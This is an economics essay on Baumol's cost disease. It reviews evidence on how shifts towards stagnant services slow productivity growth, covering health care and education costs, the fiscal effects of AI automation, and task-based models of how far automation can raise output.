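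The proof relies on a threshold for productivity growth in stagnant services, between zero and the progressive rate. Progressive services eventually take the whole budget if this growth is below the threshold, and stagnant services do if it is above. In the second case, stagnant services are by definition improving at a respectable pace. When stagnant services improve more slowly, their relative price rises faster, which drives customers away, and the income effect weakens, as it did with slower growth in the earlier haircut example. The result holds however strong the income effect is, though a strong one can lower the threshold.

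For the next several decades, the projections matter more than the theorem. The table gives projected growth in output per adjusted hour if productivity in each group keeps growing at its average rate over some past period.

| Assumption about future productivity | 2019–39 | 2069–89 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1979–2019 | 0.99% | 0.89% | 0.10 |
| As in 1999–2019 | 0.81% | 0.74% | 0.07 |
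| As in 2007–19 | 0.47% | 0.45% | 0.02 |
| As in 1999–2019, but no growth in stagnant services | 0.73% | 0.65% | 0.08 |
| As in 1999–2019, with services in six groups | 0.87% | 0.73% | 0.14 |

Duernecker and colleagues compare these slowdowns with the past drag of 0.16 points, but that figure is an average over seventy years, while the slowdowns are changes from the beginning of a period to its end. An earlier version of their work, a column for the research network CEPR, allows a fairer comparison. There they calculated that productivity growth was 0.9 points lower in 1987–2007 than in 1947–67, and that shifts between industries accounted for 0.3 points of the fall. Most of the projected slowdowns are small compared with that 0.3.

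The part of the result that depends on substitution is less secure. A σ of 1.03 is barely above one, and a version of the model with σ at exactly one and no income effect between the two kinds of services fits the national data almost as well. The better evidence comes from an American survey of household spending for 1999–2015, with about 87,000 observations. Duernecker and colleagues use it to estimate σ at between 1.23 and 1.51. But the survey records only what households themselves pay, and governments and employers pay much of the cost of schools and hospitals.

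The results also depend on how industries are grouped. The last row of the table replaces the progressive and stagnant groups with six ordinary ones, such as transport, finance and government services. The parameters that govern substitution are then all between zero and one, so the theorem no longer applies, and the projected slowdown doubles from 0.07 to 0.14 points. Projected growth still stays well above zero for the rest of the century, but more because spending shifts slowly than because stagnant services are guaranteed to lose share.

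All these projections extrapolate from past productivity growth, so they leave out any acceleration from AI. The fitted model suggests that if only progressive services sped up, stagnant services would keep roughly their present 60% of spending on services, because σ is so close to one. Total growth would rise, but would stay well below the rate in progressive services.

### Europe

*Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe* (Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez, 2021) applies the same kind of accounting to 26 European countries, Japan and the United States. In 14 western members of the European Union, output per hour grew by 2.0% a year between 1970 and 2017, but would have grown by 2.4% if industry shares had stayed at their 1970 levels. This drag of 0.4 percentage points is twice the American figure by the same method. Spain lost 0.8 points, while Ireland and Luxembourg gained from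 the shift between industries. The newer members, whose data begin in 1995, lost nothing on average.

By these numbers, the cost disease played a modest part in Europe's long slowdown. Growth in the 14 countries fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–85 to 0.8% in 2002–17. If industry shares had stayed at their 1970–85 levels, it would still have fallen to 1.1%. The shift towards stagnant services therefore explains about 0.3 points of the 2.4-point fall, although Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez describe it as one of the main causes. They also point out that countries catching up after the war were bound to slow down.

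Over 2017–27, they expect further shifts to lower annual growth by 0.35 percentage points in the 14 European countries, against 0.06 in the United States. European services improve more slowly than American ones, and Europe still has more industry to lose. The projected losses are smaller than the European average in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, at between 0.15 and 0.22 points, and larger in Ireland (0.84) and Greece (0.59).

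The forecast attributes nearly all of the projected growth in western Europe's service share to business services, and assumes that their productivity will fall by 0.4% a year. Depending so heavily on this industry is a weakness, because much of its output goes to other firms, so Oulton's objection applies to it, and because Hartwig and Krämer found that many European statistical offices were measuring its prices badly.

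Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol’s Cost Disease*, concludes instead that the disease matters less as countries develop and causes only minor declines in productivity growth. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez suspect that the results differ because Şen uses two service sectors and they use nine. The American projections are consistent with this explanation, since they show a larger slowdown when services are divided into more groups. Nine groups capture shifts that two would hide, but they require estimating many more parameters from the same few decades of data.

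### Switzerland, where the drag is missing

Hartwig applied Nordhaus's tests to 42 Swiss industries over 1991–2007 and found no growth drag. The table compares average estimates for the two countries. Each estimate shows how much growth in another quantity differs when an industry's productivity grows one percentage point faster.

| | United States, 1948–2001 | Switzerland, 1991–2007 |
|---|---|---|
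| Prices | nearly −1 | −0.16 to −0.20 |
| Real output | +0.66 to +0.72 | +0.65 to +0.67 |
| Spending | negative | +0.44 to +0.50 |
| Employment or hours | −0.28 to −0.34 | −0.34 to −0.35 |
| Wages | +0.04 | +0.01 to +0.02 |

Real output and employment behaved almost identically in the two countries, but prices did not. Swiss industries that became more productive cut their prices only a little, so their revenue rose as their output grew. Their share of spending rose even as their share of jobs fell. Hartwig calculated that average GDP growth for the whole period was 1.22% a year with the industry shares of 1990 and 1.62% with those of 2007, whereas Baumol's model predicts lower growth with the later shares.

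Finance contributed most to this result. Its share of value added rose from 3.8% to 9.2%, while its productivity apparently grew by 3.8% a year and its prices by 3.5%. Since wages barely responded to productivity, Hartwig suspects that the gains went mostly to profits, though he is puzzled that the share of wages in Swiss GDP also rose.

The Swiss case is an exception to the idea that stagnant industries must take a growing share of spending, but a fragile one. It covers less than two decades and ends in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Hartwig warns of severe measurement problems in finance. His growth test also averages the growth of output rather than productivity, so an industry can raise the average by hiring more workers without becoming more productive. Still, prices do not automatically follow costs. If firms with AI kept their productivity gains as profit, as Swiss banks may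 have done, the progressive sector's share of spending could hold up for some time.

### Was the disease cured in the 1990s?

American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year between 1973 and 1995, and then the rate doubled. Triplett and Bosworth (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, found that services had shared in the revival, and declared in their subtitle that "Baumol's Disease" had been cured. Productivity growth had picked up in 15 of 22 service industries, so the improvement was not due to just a couple of them.

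Triplett and Bosworth traced the improvement in service-sector labour productivity to faster total factor productivity growth, investment in information technology and greater use of bought-in inputs. In a later book chapter, they calculated that service industries accounted for 80% of information technology's contribution to labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. They concluded that it was no longer valid to call services a drag on growth. This seriously challenged Baumol's argument, because a general-purpose technology seemed to be raising productivity in work where it had traditionally stagnated.

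Hartwig, in *Productivity Growth in Service Industries*, was early to question Triplett and Bosworth's claim that the disease had been cured. He pointed to studies that traced America's lead over Europe to an acceleration in relatively few service industries that Europe did not match. Data over a longer period also count against the claim. Duernecker and colleagues' averages imply that productivity in progressive services grew by about 2.5% a year between 1989 and 2007, then by about 1% a year between 2007 and 2019. In stagnant services it grew by only about 0.2% a year even in the earlier period, which includes the whole boom. Shifts between industries continued to reduce TFP growth, by 0.26 percentage points a year from 1999 to 2009.

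Few stagnant services have become progressive and remained so. Duernecker and colleagues divided the years 1947–2019 in half and found that 4 service industries had moved from stagnant to progressive, 11 had moved the other way, and 22 had stayed in the same category. Those 22 make up about four fifths of service output, so being stagnant is fairly persistent, though not permanent.

The episode shows that a new technology can raise productivity growth across a wide range of services within a few years. But it did not close the gap between the fastest and slowest industries, and the drag on economic growth depends on that gap.

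### Do services only look stagnant?

Alwyn Young argued in *Structural Transformation, the Mismeasurement of Productivity Growth, and the Cost Disease* (2014) that services may appear to improve slowly in industry accounts because they are expanding. The argument starts from the premise that people's skills carry over only loosely from one sector to another, as Marginal Revolution's *Is the cost disease of services an illusion?* (2014) explains. A growing industry therefore has to hire people who are less suited to it, while a shrinking one can keep its best workers.

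In a hypothetical shirt factory with ten workers, the slowest makes 1 shirt an hour, the next makes 2, and so on up to 10, for an average of 5.5. The five slowest leave to become barbers. The average among those who remain is 8, a rise of 45%, although nobody makes shirts any faster. If the newcomers cut hair more slowly than the existing barbers, the barbershop's average productivity falls. Statisticians would then record rising productivity in the factory and falling productivity in the barbershop, even though technology had not changed in either.

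Young's argument depends on workers who are relatively better suited to a job also being better at it in absolute terms, and on this effect being large. To measure the effect, Young used changes in defence spending, which move workers between industries for reasons that have little to do with those industries' productivity. He found that workers' average effectiveness fell substantially as an industry's share of employment grew, but the estimate was imprecise. He therefore described similar underlying productivity growth in goods and services only as a plausible alternative.

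If Young is right, much of the measured drag is a side effect of people changing jobs. It would fade once employment shares stopped changing, whereas a drag that comes from the nature of the work would continue. The skill adjustment that Duernecker and colleagues use cannot show whether Young is right, because it accounts for pay differences between broad groups of workers but not for differences within a group, such as one graduate having more talent for teaching than another.

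Martin Shu has since tested the idea in *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, using American data on the earnings of people who changed sector. Former manufacturing workers earned less than existing staff in education, health and public services, as Young's argument would suggest. In professional services they earned more, so they probably raised the average there. Shu concluded that, overall, selection contributes little to the cost disease. Earnings are an imperfect guide to productivity, especially in public services, but they are more direct evidence than an imprecise estimate based on defence budgets.

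Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality. Duernecker and colleagues give the example of expensive restaurants replacing cheap ones. If the accounts include the extra cooks and waiters but not the improvement in the meals, productivity seems to fall. Measured productivity in restaurants and bars has fallen by 0.5% a year since the war.

If three quarters of the relative price rise in stagnant services were really unrecorded quality improvement, projected growth over 2019–89 would rise from 0.78% to 1.19% a year. Growth would still slow slightly under this extreme assumption, by 0.03 percentage points between the first and last twenty years instead of 0.07.

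## Health care and education

Outside the arts, hospitals and schools are the standard examples of the cost disease. In *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, Baumol (1995) treated it as a lasting feature of medical spending to which societies would have to adapt.

According to federal accounts, Americans spent 5% of GDP on health care in 1960 and 18% in 2024. Over that time the consumer price index for medical care rose about 25-fold and consumer prices as a whole rose ten- to elevenfold, so medical care became roughly 2.4 times as expensive relative to the average. If the amount of care had only kept pace with the rest of the economy, this increase in its relative price would have raised health care's share of GDP from 5% to 12%. Unless the price index is wrong, the rest of the rise means that Americans also bought more or better care.

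Unlike health care spending, American spending on schools and colleges has not kept rising as a share of GDP. It rose from under 5% in 1960 to nearly 7% in 1970, and has mostly stayed between 6% and 8% since, even though college tuition has roughly tripled relative to other prices since the early 1980s. One reason the share levelled off is that children make up a much smaller part of the population than they did in 1970.

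### A test that needs no medical prices

Medical price indices are unreliable, so in 2008 Jochen Hartwig proposed a test that does not use them. It uses the "Baumol variable", which is wage growth minus growth in output per worker, both measured for the whole economy.

The haircut economy shows why a gap between wage growth and productivity growth might predict health spending. Suppose half of all workers are barbers and the other half make shirts, and that everyone's pay rises by 2% a year, along with output per shirt-maker. Output per worker then grows by 1% on average, so wages grow one percentage point faster than productivity. This gap exists only because barbers get the raise without producing more. The wider it is, the faster the cost of haircuts should rise, and the same should be true of health care if doctors and nurses also get raises without producing more.

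Hartwig found this pattern in 19 OECD countries, and his test has been widely used since. Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024), in *Baumol’s Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care*, applied it to 23 countries for 1971–2019. After controlling for GDP growth, they found that a one-percentage-point increase in the Baumol variable was associated with 0.65 to 0.80 percentage points more growth in health spending per person. They do not claim the relationship is causal.

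Inflation alone could produce a correlation like this, because in a year when all wages and prices rise by 10%, health spending probably does too. Hartwig and his co-authors therefore adjust both wages and health spending for inflation. The Baumol variable then equals the growth of labour's share of national income.

The adjustment also removes most of what the test was meant to detect. Wages are the only cost in the haircut economy, so labour's share of income is 100% every year and the adjusted variable is always zero, even though haircuts get steadily more expensive. In the data that Celebi and colleagues use, the adjusted variable averages 0.0% a year. A variable that averages zero may help explain why health spending grows faster in some years than in others, but it cannot explain why spending has grown for half a century.

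Some of the correlation may also be mechanical, because the researchers divide both wages and health spending by the same price index. When oil prices jump, for example, so does Norway's index, and real pay and real health spending both appear to fall. Leaving out Norway lowers the estimate more than leaving out any other country, but only from about 0.69 to 0.64. The estimates are considerably lower when they use the previous year's value of the Baumol variable.

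Some sceptics accept that the cost disease affects nursing homes but not that it affects hospitals, where new technology keeps arriving. Celebi and colleagues compared long-term care with all other care by running thousands of regressions with different control variables. In the version that limits the influence of outliers, the average coefficient was 0.92 for long-term care and 0.69 for other care. They report that this difference is overwhelmingly significant, but they treat each regression as separate evidence, although all use the same 23 countries. A more conventional test in the same paper shows little sign of a difference.

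### Smaller estimates and a failed replication

Colombier (2017), in *Drivers of Healthcare Expenditure*, used an adjusted Baumol variable and found a weaker effect. In the example above, wages grow 1% a year faster than productivity, but the cost of a haircut rises by 2% a year. Dividing the 1% by the barbers' share of the workforce, one half, gives the 2%. With an adjustment of this kind, Colombier estimated from data on 20 OECD countries over 1970–2010 that the cost disease exerts only 15–40% of its potential effect on health spending.

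The size of the correction depends on which workers are counted in the workforce share it uses. *Determinants of China's health expenditure growth* (2021), which applies Colombier's formula, counts only health workers. But teachers, barbers and police officers also contribute to pay growing faster than productivity. If stagnant services employ half of all workers and health care employs a tenth, dividing by a tenth instead of a half makes the predicted rise in costs five times too large and the estimated effect five times too small.

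Laurie Bates and Rexford Santerre studied the 50 American states over 1980–2009. Their results supported the cost disease, but the effect was fairly small, which Celebi and colleagues attributed mainly to the same correction. Comparing states may also understate the effect, because doctors and nurses can move, so a boom in one state may raise hospital pay in a neighboring state too.

In *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, Atanda and Reed (2020) reproduced Hartwig's 2008 results but concluded that he had tested the wrong hypothesis. When they tested what they consider the right one on the same data, they strongly rejected the cost disease as an explanation for rising health spending.

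Atanda, Menclova and Reed (2018), in *Is health care infected by Baumol's cost disease?*, used a two-sector model like Baumol's to predict that, as productivity rises across the economy, health care should employ a growing share of workers and its relative price should go up. They found little evidence of either in 28 OECD countries from 1995 onwards. But productivity growth was mostly slow over those two decades, which would make such effects hard to detect, and their price test depends on the medical price indices that Hartwig had tried to avoid. Hartwig (2011) used those indices himself for nine countries, and found that health spending did rise with the relative price of care.

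Pomp and Vujic (2008), in *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect*, used productivity growth itself, which is closer to the cause in Baumol's theory. In their OECD data, 1% more output per worker across the economy went with about 0.5% more real health spending. But higher productivity also raises incomes, and the income effect is very hard to separate from the cost disease in national totals.

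These regressions settle little because they rest on conflicting interpretations of what the theory predicts, and even the favourable ones provide better evidence about short-run fluctuations than about the long rise in spending. Comparing prices, pay and staffing across services is cruder but addresses the question more directly.

### What schools and colleges spend more on

Robert Archibald and David Feldman, economists at the College of William & Mary, found that the price of American higher education had moved over several decades much like the price of dentistry and other services that depend on highly educated workers. This is evidence against an older theory by Howard Bowen (not Baumol's co-author William Bowen) that colleges raise all the money they can and spend all they raise, because dentistry's price followed a similar path even though dentists do not run on donations and state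 grants.

Colleges and dentists both depend on college graduates, whose pay has risen faster than other people's since about 1980. This would have made both more expensive even if productivity had grown equally fast everywhere. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Helland and Tabarrok compared industries and found that costs rose most where productivity grew slowly, especially in industries that employ many graduates. This suggests that slow productivity growth and the faster rise in graduates' pay work together to raise costs.

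Manabu Nose has looked for the cost disease in public spending on education, where governments usually set both teachers' pay and class sizes. American public schools show why it helps to consider pay and class size separately. Real spending per pupil has more than doubled since 1970, but average teachers' salaries are only slightly higher after inflation. The number of pupils per teacher fell from about 22 to about 15, so there are over 40% more teachers per pupil, and schools have hired even more staff of other kinds.

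In Baumol's quintet, the number of players stays the same and their pay goes up. American schools since 1970 have instead spent most of the extra money on more staff and more generous benefits, and little of it on teachers' salaries. Helland and Tabarrok reasonably see smaller classes as something that a richer country chooses to buy, but that makes this part of the rise in spending an income effect rather than cost disease.

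### Rival explanations

Helland and Tabarrok's strongest argument against rival explanations is that prices have risen steadily in many services that have little else in common. An explanation specific to one sector, such as malpractice suits in health care or teachers' unions in education, cannot account for rising prices in the other, so a single cause that covers both is attractive. But several causes may have contributed, and some of them have good evidence behind them.

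Hospitals now offer joint replacements, scans and cancer drugs that did not exist in 1960. *The Impact of Technological Advancements on Health Spending* (Marino and Lorenzoni, 2019) reviews the research on how such advances affect spending for the OECD. If new treatments drive spending, it should rise mainly because patients get more and different care, whereas the cost disease should make even an unchanged treatment more expensive. Helland and Tabarrok argue that quality has improved only a little and so explains only a small part of the increase. This is plausible for schools, but studies of heart attacks make it doubtful for medicine.

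Growth in administration probably explains less of the rise in American school costs than staff numbers suggest. Teachers fell from about 60% of public-school staff in 1970 to about half today, but the other staff include classroom aides, nurses and bus drivers as well as managers. The cost disease raises the pay of teachers and administrators alike, so it should leave instruction's share of the budget roughly unchanged, whereas administrative growth should shrink it. According to Helland and Tabarrok, that share has changed little.

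Helland and Tabarrok also compared industries and found that growth in regulation was a poor predictor of rising prices. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex was impressed but noted that this is not proof, because governments do not choose at random which industries to regulate. Tracking the effects of particular rules would be more convincing. If licensing laws raise costs, prices should jump in states that tighten them but not in neighbouring states that don't.

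Regulation can also make a service stagnant. A law that forbids nurses to do work they could safely do limits how many patients each doctor can treat. The price of care then rises as Baumol described, and anyone comparing productivity and prices would attribute the rise to the cost disease, even though a legislature could change the law behind it.

A hospital with no competitors nearby has market power, so it can charge more than its costs justify. If market power were the main cause of rising prices, prices would grow faster than costs, profit margins would widen, and prices would rise after mergers. Market power would also have to keep growing, because a constant amount would only keep prices high.

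This distinction matters for the United States, which spends about twice as much of its GDP on health care as the average OECD country. The cost disease should affect all rich countries, so it is a poor explanation for that gap, though a much better one for the rise in health costs that those countries share. In 2017 the columnist George Will blamed the cost disease for American health costs. The Center for Economic and Policy Research called this a misdiagnosis in *Baumol's Disease?*, partly because productivity does not always grow more slowly in services than in manufacturing.

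Patients who pay only a small part of the bill have little reason to look for a cheaper hospital, and student loans may similarly weaken students' reason to look for a cheaper college. *Estimating the drivers and projecting long-term public health expenditure* (Medeiros and Schwierz, 2013) links the rise in European public health spending in the 1970s to wider insurance coverage. *You Don’t Understand the ‘Chart of the Century’* (Vincent) describes "cost disease socialism", in which governments subsidise demand while restricting supply.

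Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Atul Gupta found in 2017 that American spending on veterinary care had grown rapidly, much as spending on human health care had. Few pets are insured, so subsidies such as insurance cannot be the only cause of the growth. But insurance probably makes the cost disease worse. Insured patients hardly notice when care becomes more expensive, which keeps the elasticity of substitution (σ) low and so pushes up health care's share of spending.

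The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, wondered how American factory workers' pay could be forcing up the pay of violinists and teachers when it had not risen much itself. Kling, in *The Tabarrok rejoinder*, suggests that goods became cheap partly because foreign factories began supplying them. Services then look expensive by comparison, but domestic incomes rise by less than they would if the productivity gains had been made at home. This would help explain why many Americans feel that college and health care have become harder to afford, which should not happen to the average household under the pure cost disease. If Kling is right, there should also be a difference between goods that are easy to import and goods that are not.

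My reading of the evidence would be too neat if it gave each cause a percentage.

The causes of rising costs in health care and education reinforce one another, and no study separates all their effects. The cost disease best explains the long rise in the relative price of services across rich countries. It explains much less about why Americans pay more than people in other rich countries, or why hospitals and schools use far more workers and machines than in 1970.

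### Counting hours or counting results

All these comparisons depend on how statisticians measure the output of hospitals and schools. If they count an hour of teaching as a unit of output, a teacher's measured productivity can never rise. National accountants value much government output at its cost of production because it is not sold in a market. Until 1998, Britain's statisticians assumed that the output of most public services grew as fast as their inputs.

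Counting treatments measures health care output better than counting hours. If surgeons send patients home after a day instead of a week, an index based on days in hospital shows a large fall in output, while one based on operations shows higher productivity. But counting operations still misses improvements in their results, such as more patients surviving.

In 1998 David Cutler, Mark McClellan, Joseph Newhouse and Dahlia Remler tried to measure results directly, using heart attacks treated between 1983 and 1994. Treatment became steadily more expensive when priced in the usual way, as a list of hospital services. They then put a value on the extra months that patients lived and subtracted it from the extra cost. On that basis the real price of treating a heart attack fell by about 1% a year, which suggests that the activity was not stagnant. This estimate depends on the value given to a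 year of life and on how much of the longer survival was due to treatment. Heart attack treatment is also one of medicine's successes, so other kinds of care may have improved less.

Britain's statistics office now counts treatments and adjusts them for results such as survival and waiting times. It estimates that productivity in public health care grew slowly between the mid-1990s and the pandemic, by somewhat under 1% a year.

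Schools show less sign of improvement than health care. American 17-year-olds scored 304 on the long-running federal mathematics test in 1973 and 306 in 2012, while real spending per pupil roughly doubled. Nine-year-olds improved more, from 219 to 244. Test scores also reflect families and neighbourhoods, and they miss much of what parents want from a school, but they give little reason to think that statisticians have overlooked a large rise in teaching productivity.

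*Global health 2050* (2024) distinguishes the care part of health work, which takes people's time, from the rest. Drugs and devices can improve quickly, while a nurse's visit takes as long as ever. Better results don't reduce the budget a health minister needs, because nurses have to be paid whatever the survival rate.

### Who pays

Baumol argued that economic growth lets people afford concerts even as they become more expensive, and the same applies to health care. Suppose health care starts at 18% of spending, its productivity never improves, and productivity everywhere else grows by 2% a year. If people want health care and everything else to grow at the same rate, health care will take 37% of spending after 50 years, but people will have about twice as much of both as they had at the start.

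That holds for the average person. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022), by Hartwig and Krämer, examines what happens when incomes grow unevenly. A household whose pay doesn't rise while the price of child care doubles is worse off, even if the country as a whole can afford more. Governments can pay on its behalf, but in the example above, a state that funds all health care would have to raise an extra 19% of national income in tax.

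Two theoretical papers, summarised in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), examine whether it could do so. Torben Andersen showed in 2016 that at a fixed tax rate, public spending stays a constant share of GDP as manufacturing improves. The public sector therefore does not collapse, but it can buy hardly any more of a service whose cost rises as fast as income. Andersen and Claus Kreiner showed in 2017 that a government can maintain its services without making any household worse off, provided it raises average tax rates at every level of income, which may be politically difficult.

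Neither paper includes capital, which matters if machines do more of the work. Bastani and colleagues add it in a model of the European Union, where governments tax labour income at about 37% and capital income at about 20%. In their main scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, AI lets capital take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Public services here include education, health, social work, administration and defence. Each newly automated task is at first 20% cheaper.

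The effect on the budget depends on whether public services grow as much as people would choose if they paid the full cost themselves, or the government holds them at today's level. The table shows the changes as percentages of the economy's value added, with tax rates unchanged.

| | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of spending on services | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of income shifting to capital | +0.79 | +0.91 |
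| Change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Growth of real output | 12.3% | 14.0% |

When public services follow demand, the deficit grows even though the economy is an eighth larger. The cost disease adds less than a tenth of a point to the deficit. Wages rise by 2.8%, but the relative cost of public services rises by only 1.5%, which barely changes the share of spending that goes to services when the elasticity of substitution between public and private consumption is 0.67. Most of the increase in the deficit comes from a fall of about 4.5 percentage points in labour's share of income. Because the tax rate on labour income is 17 points higher than the rate on capital income, this fall reduces revenue by nearly 0.8 points.

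In the model, automating public services faster does not reduce the deficit, because it makes the services cheaper but also moves more income from labour to capital. If automation is as fast in public services as in the private sector, the deficit rises by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. AI that helps doctors and teachers get more done without replacing them has the opposite effect, because services become cheaper and labour's share of income does not change. If AI helps only private-sector workers in this way, wages rise everywhere and public services become more expensive, as in the classic cost disease.

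The model probably understates demand for services, because it assumes that demand grows only in proportion to income. It also assumes that everyone keeps a job. On the other hand, it assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments tied them to wages instead, benefits would fall by about 1.5 points relative to value added. That would more than cover the larger deficit, but pensioners would receive less.

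Who owns the machines matters more than any of this. If foreign investors finance all the new capital and pay tax only in their own countries, the European deficit rises by 2.9 points whether or not public services grow. If the owners are domestic and tax rates stay the same, governments could expand public services by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, less than the 11.3% that people would want.

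## Why automating most tasks may not be enough

In the European budget model, AI took over another 5% of private-sector tasks and output grew by about an eighth. People who expect explosive growth imagine far more automation, perhaps of nearly all tasks. If machines did 95% of the work, the economy might become a few times richer and then slow down, or it might grow faster and faster, depending mainly on the remaining 5%.

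### From industries to tasks

Suppose ten people run a café. Three take orders, seven cook, and every meal has to be ordered and cooked. If a machine takes over the ordering and the three order-takers go home, the café serves no more meals, because it still has seven cooks. If the order-takers move to the kitchen instead, it can serve 10/7 as many meals, or 43% more. A better ordering machine wouldn't raise that number further, because the café would still be limited by how much ten people can cook.

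Ordering and cooking cannot replace each other at all, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is zero. Aghion and colleagues built a model of a whole economy in which σ between tasks can take any value below one. People can do every task, and once a task has been automated, a unit of capital can do what a unit of labour did. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks. Capital K is spread evenly over those tasks, and labour L over the rest. Leaving out general technical progress, output is

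Y = [β^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is much easier to read at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

As K grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and output approaches L/(1−β)². With one unit of labour and half of the tasks automated, output approaches 4 but never reaches it, however many machines are added.

Automating another task also leaves less capital for each task already automated, so it raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour.

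### Why labour can keep its share of income

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation is the special case σ = 1. There, capital's share of income rises as machines take over more tasks, and so does the growth rate. Yet both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, while machines took over one job after another. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a σ below one. In their model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

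(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

Wider automation (a higher β) raises capital's share, but more capital per worker lowers it. The added capital makes automated tasks cheaper, and with σ below one, people do not buy enough more of them to offset the lower price. The table shows both effects at σ = 0.5.

| | Tasks automated | Capital per worker | Capital's share of income | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
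| Start | 50% | 2 | 33% | 2.7 |
| Wider automation only | 67% | 2 | 67% | 3.0 |
| More machines only | 50% | 8 | 11% | 3.6 |
| Both | 67% | 8 | 33% | 6.0 |

Either change alone raises output only a little. Together they more than double it and leave capital's share where it began.

Aghion and colleagues show that this balance can last if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year eventually produces growth of 2% a year. After 300 years people would do only 5% of the tasks, but in a simulation of this kind they still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do limit total output and are therefore expensive.

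The example requires that machines never get better at what they already do, which Aghion and colleagues admit is too extreme. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu dropped that requirement in 2024. Better machines push capital's share down, much as more machines do in the table, while wider automation pushes it up. Jones and Liu showed that these effects can offset each other and produce steady growth even when automation is far from complete.

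Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure the two forces in American data. They argue that a firm gains almost nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that in private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines but automated nothing new after 1950, the country's TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

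Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks had been automated and when. The automated share in those answers rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. Jones and Liu, using different assumptions, found that machines in manufacturing had hardly improved at given tasks since 1960. So the history fits a model with both forces, but nobody has established how strong each one was.

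### What perfect machines would add

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti show that the gain in output would depend only on σ and on those tasks' current share of total costs, s.

To derive it, raise output to the power (σ−1)/σ. The result is a sum with one term for the tasks about to be automated and one for the rest, and each term's part of the sum equals its share of costs. The power is negative when σ is below one, so a term gets smaller as the output of its tasks grows. When the automated tasks' output becomes infinite, their term drops to zero and a fraction 1−s of the sum is left:

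Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

Y_new/Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they assume is half of paid work and therefore a third of GDP.

| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
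| Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

(The published figure is 18%, but the formula gives 19%.) The last entry means output is multiplied by 3.4. At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite.

This result does not depend heavily on the assumption of infinite productivity. At σ = 0.5, making cognitive work ten times as productive would raise output by 43%, compared with 50% if its productivity were infinite. Once AI is good at these tasks, making it better adds little. Jones concludes that growth will not speed up until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

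The value of σ matters much more. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used 0.5 in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a slide presentation from January. They use 0.3 in the March paper, and that change alone cuts the gain from automating cognitive work from 50% to under 20%.

### What happens to the freed workers

These gains are small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold output in the remaining tasks fixed, as if every programmer and accountant whose job disappeared stopped working.

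Suppose instead that people did all the work beforehand, and that those who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones. The remaining tasks used to have a fraction 1−s of the workforce and now have all of it, so their output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Multiplying the earlier gain by this factor adds one to the exponent, and σ/(1−σ) becomes

σ/(1−σ) + 1 = 1/(1−σ)

In the café, where σ is zero and s is 30%, the first exponent gives no gain and the second gives the extra 43%. The difference is much larger when machines do nearly all the tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating 95% of tasks multiplies output by 3.6 if the freed workers stay idle and by about 72 if they move to the remaining tasks.

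Real economies already use a lot of capital. Machines and buildings can't change jobs as workers can, but more of them can be built. Suppose a third of income goes to cognitive work, a third to other work and a third to existing machines and buildings, and AI then makes all the cognitive work infinitely productive. The table shows how many times larger output would become.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
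|---|---|---|---|
| Freed workers stay idle | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| They move to other human tasks | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| They move, and other capital grows as fast as output | 2.7 | 4.0 | 16 |

So at σ = 0.5 the well-known 50% gain becomes a fourfold gain once the economy has adjusted. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because building that much capital would take decades and an accountant may make a poor electrician, the same problem Young raised about people moving into services. Still, the bottom row is a better guide to the long run than the top one. Jones and Tonetti use the fixed calculation as a preliminary step and let workers and capital move in their full model.

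The 95% refers to the work that people do at the start, not to all tasks. If machines already do 81% of all tasks, as ChatGPT estimated, then reaching 95% of all tasks means automating only about three quarters of what people still do. At σ = 0.3, that raises the ceiling on output by a factor of 6.7 rather than 72.

### How fast, and what comes after

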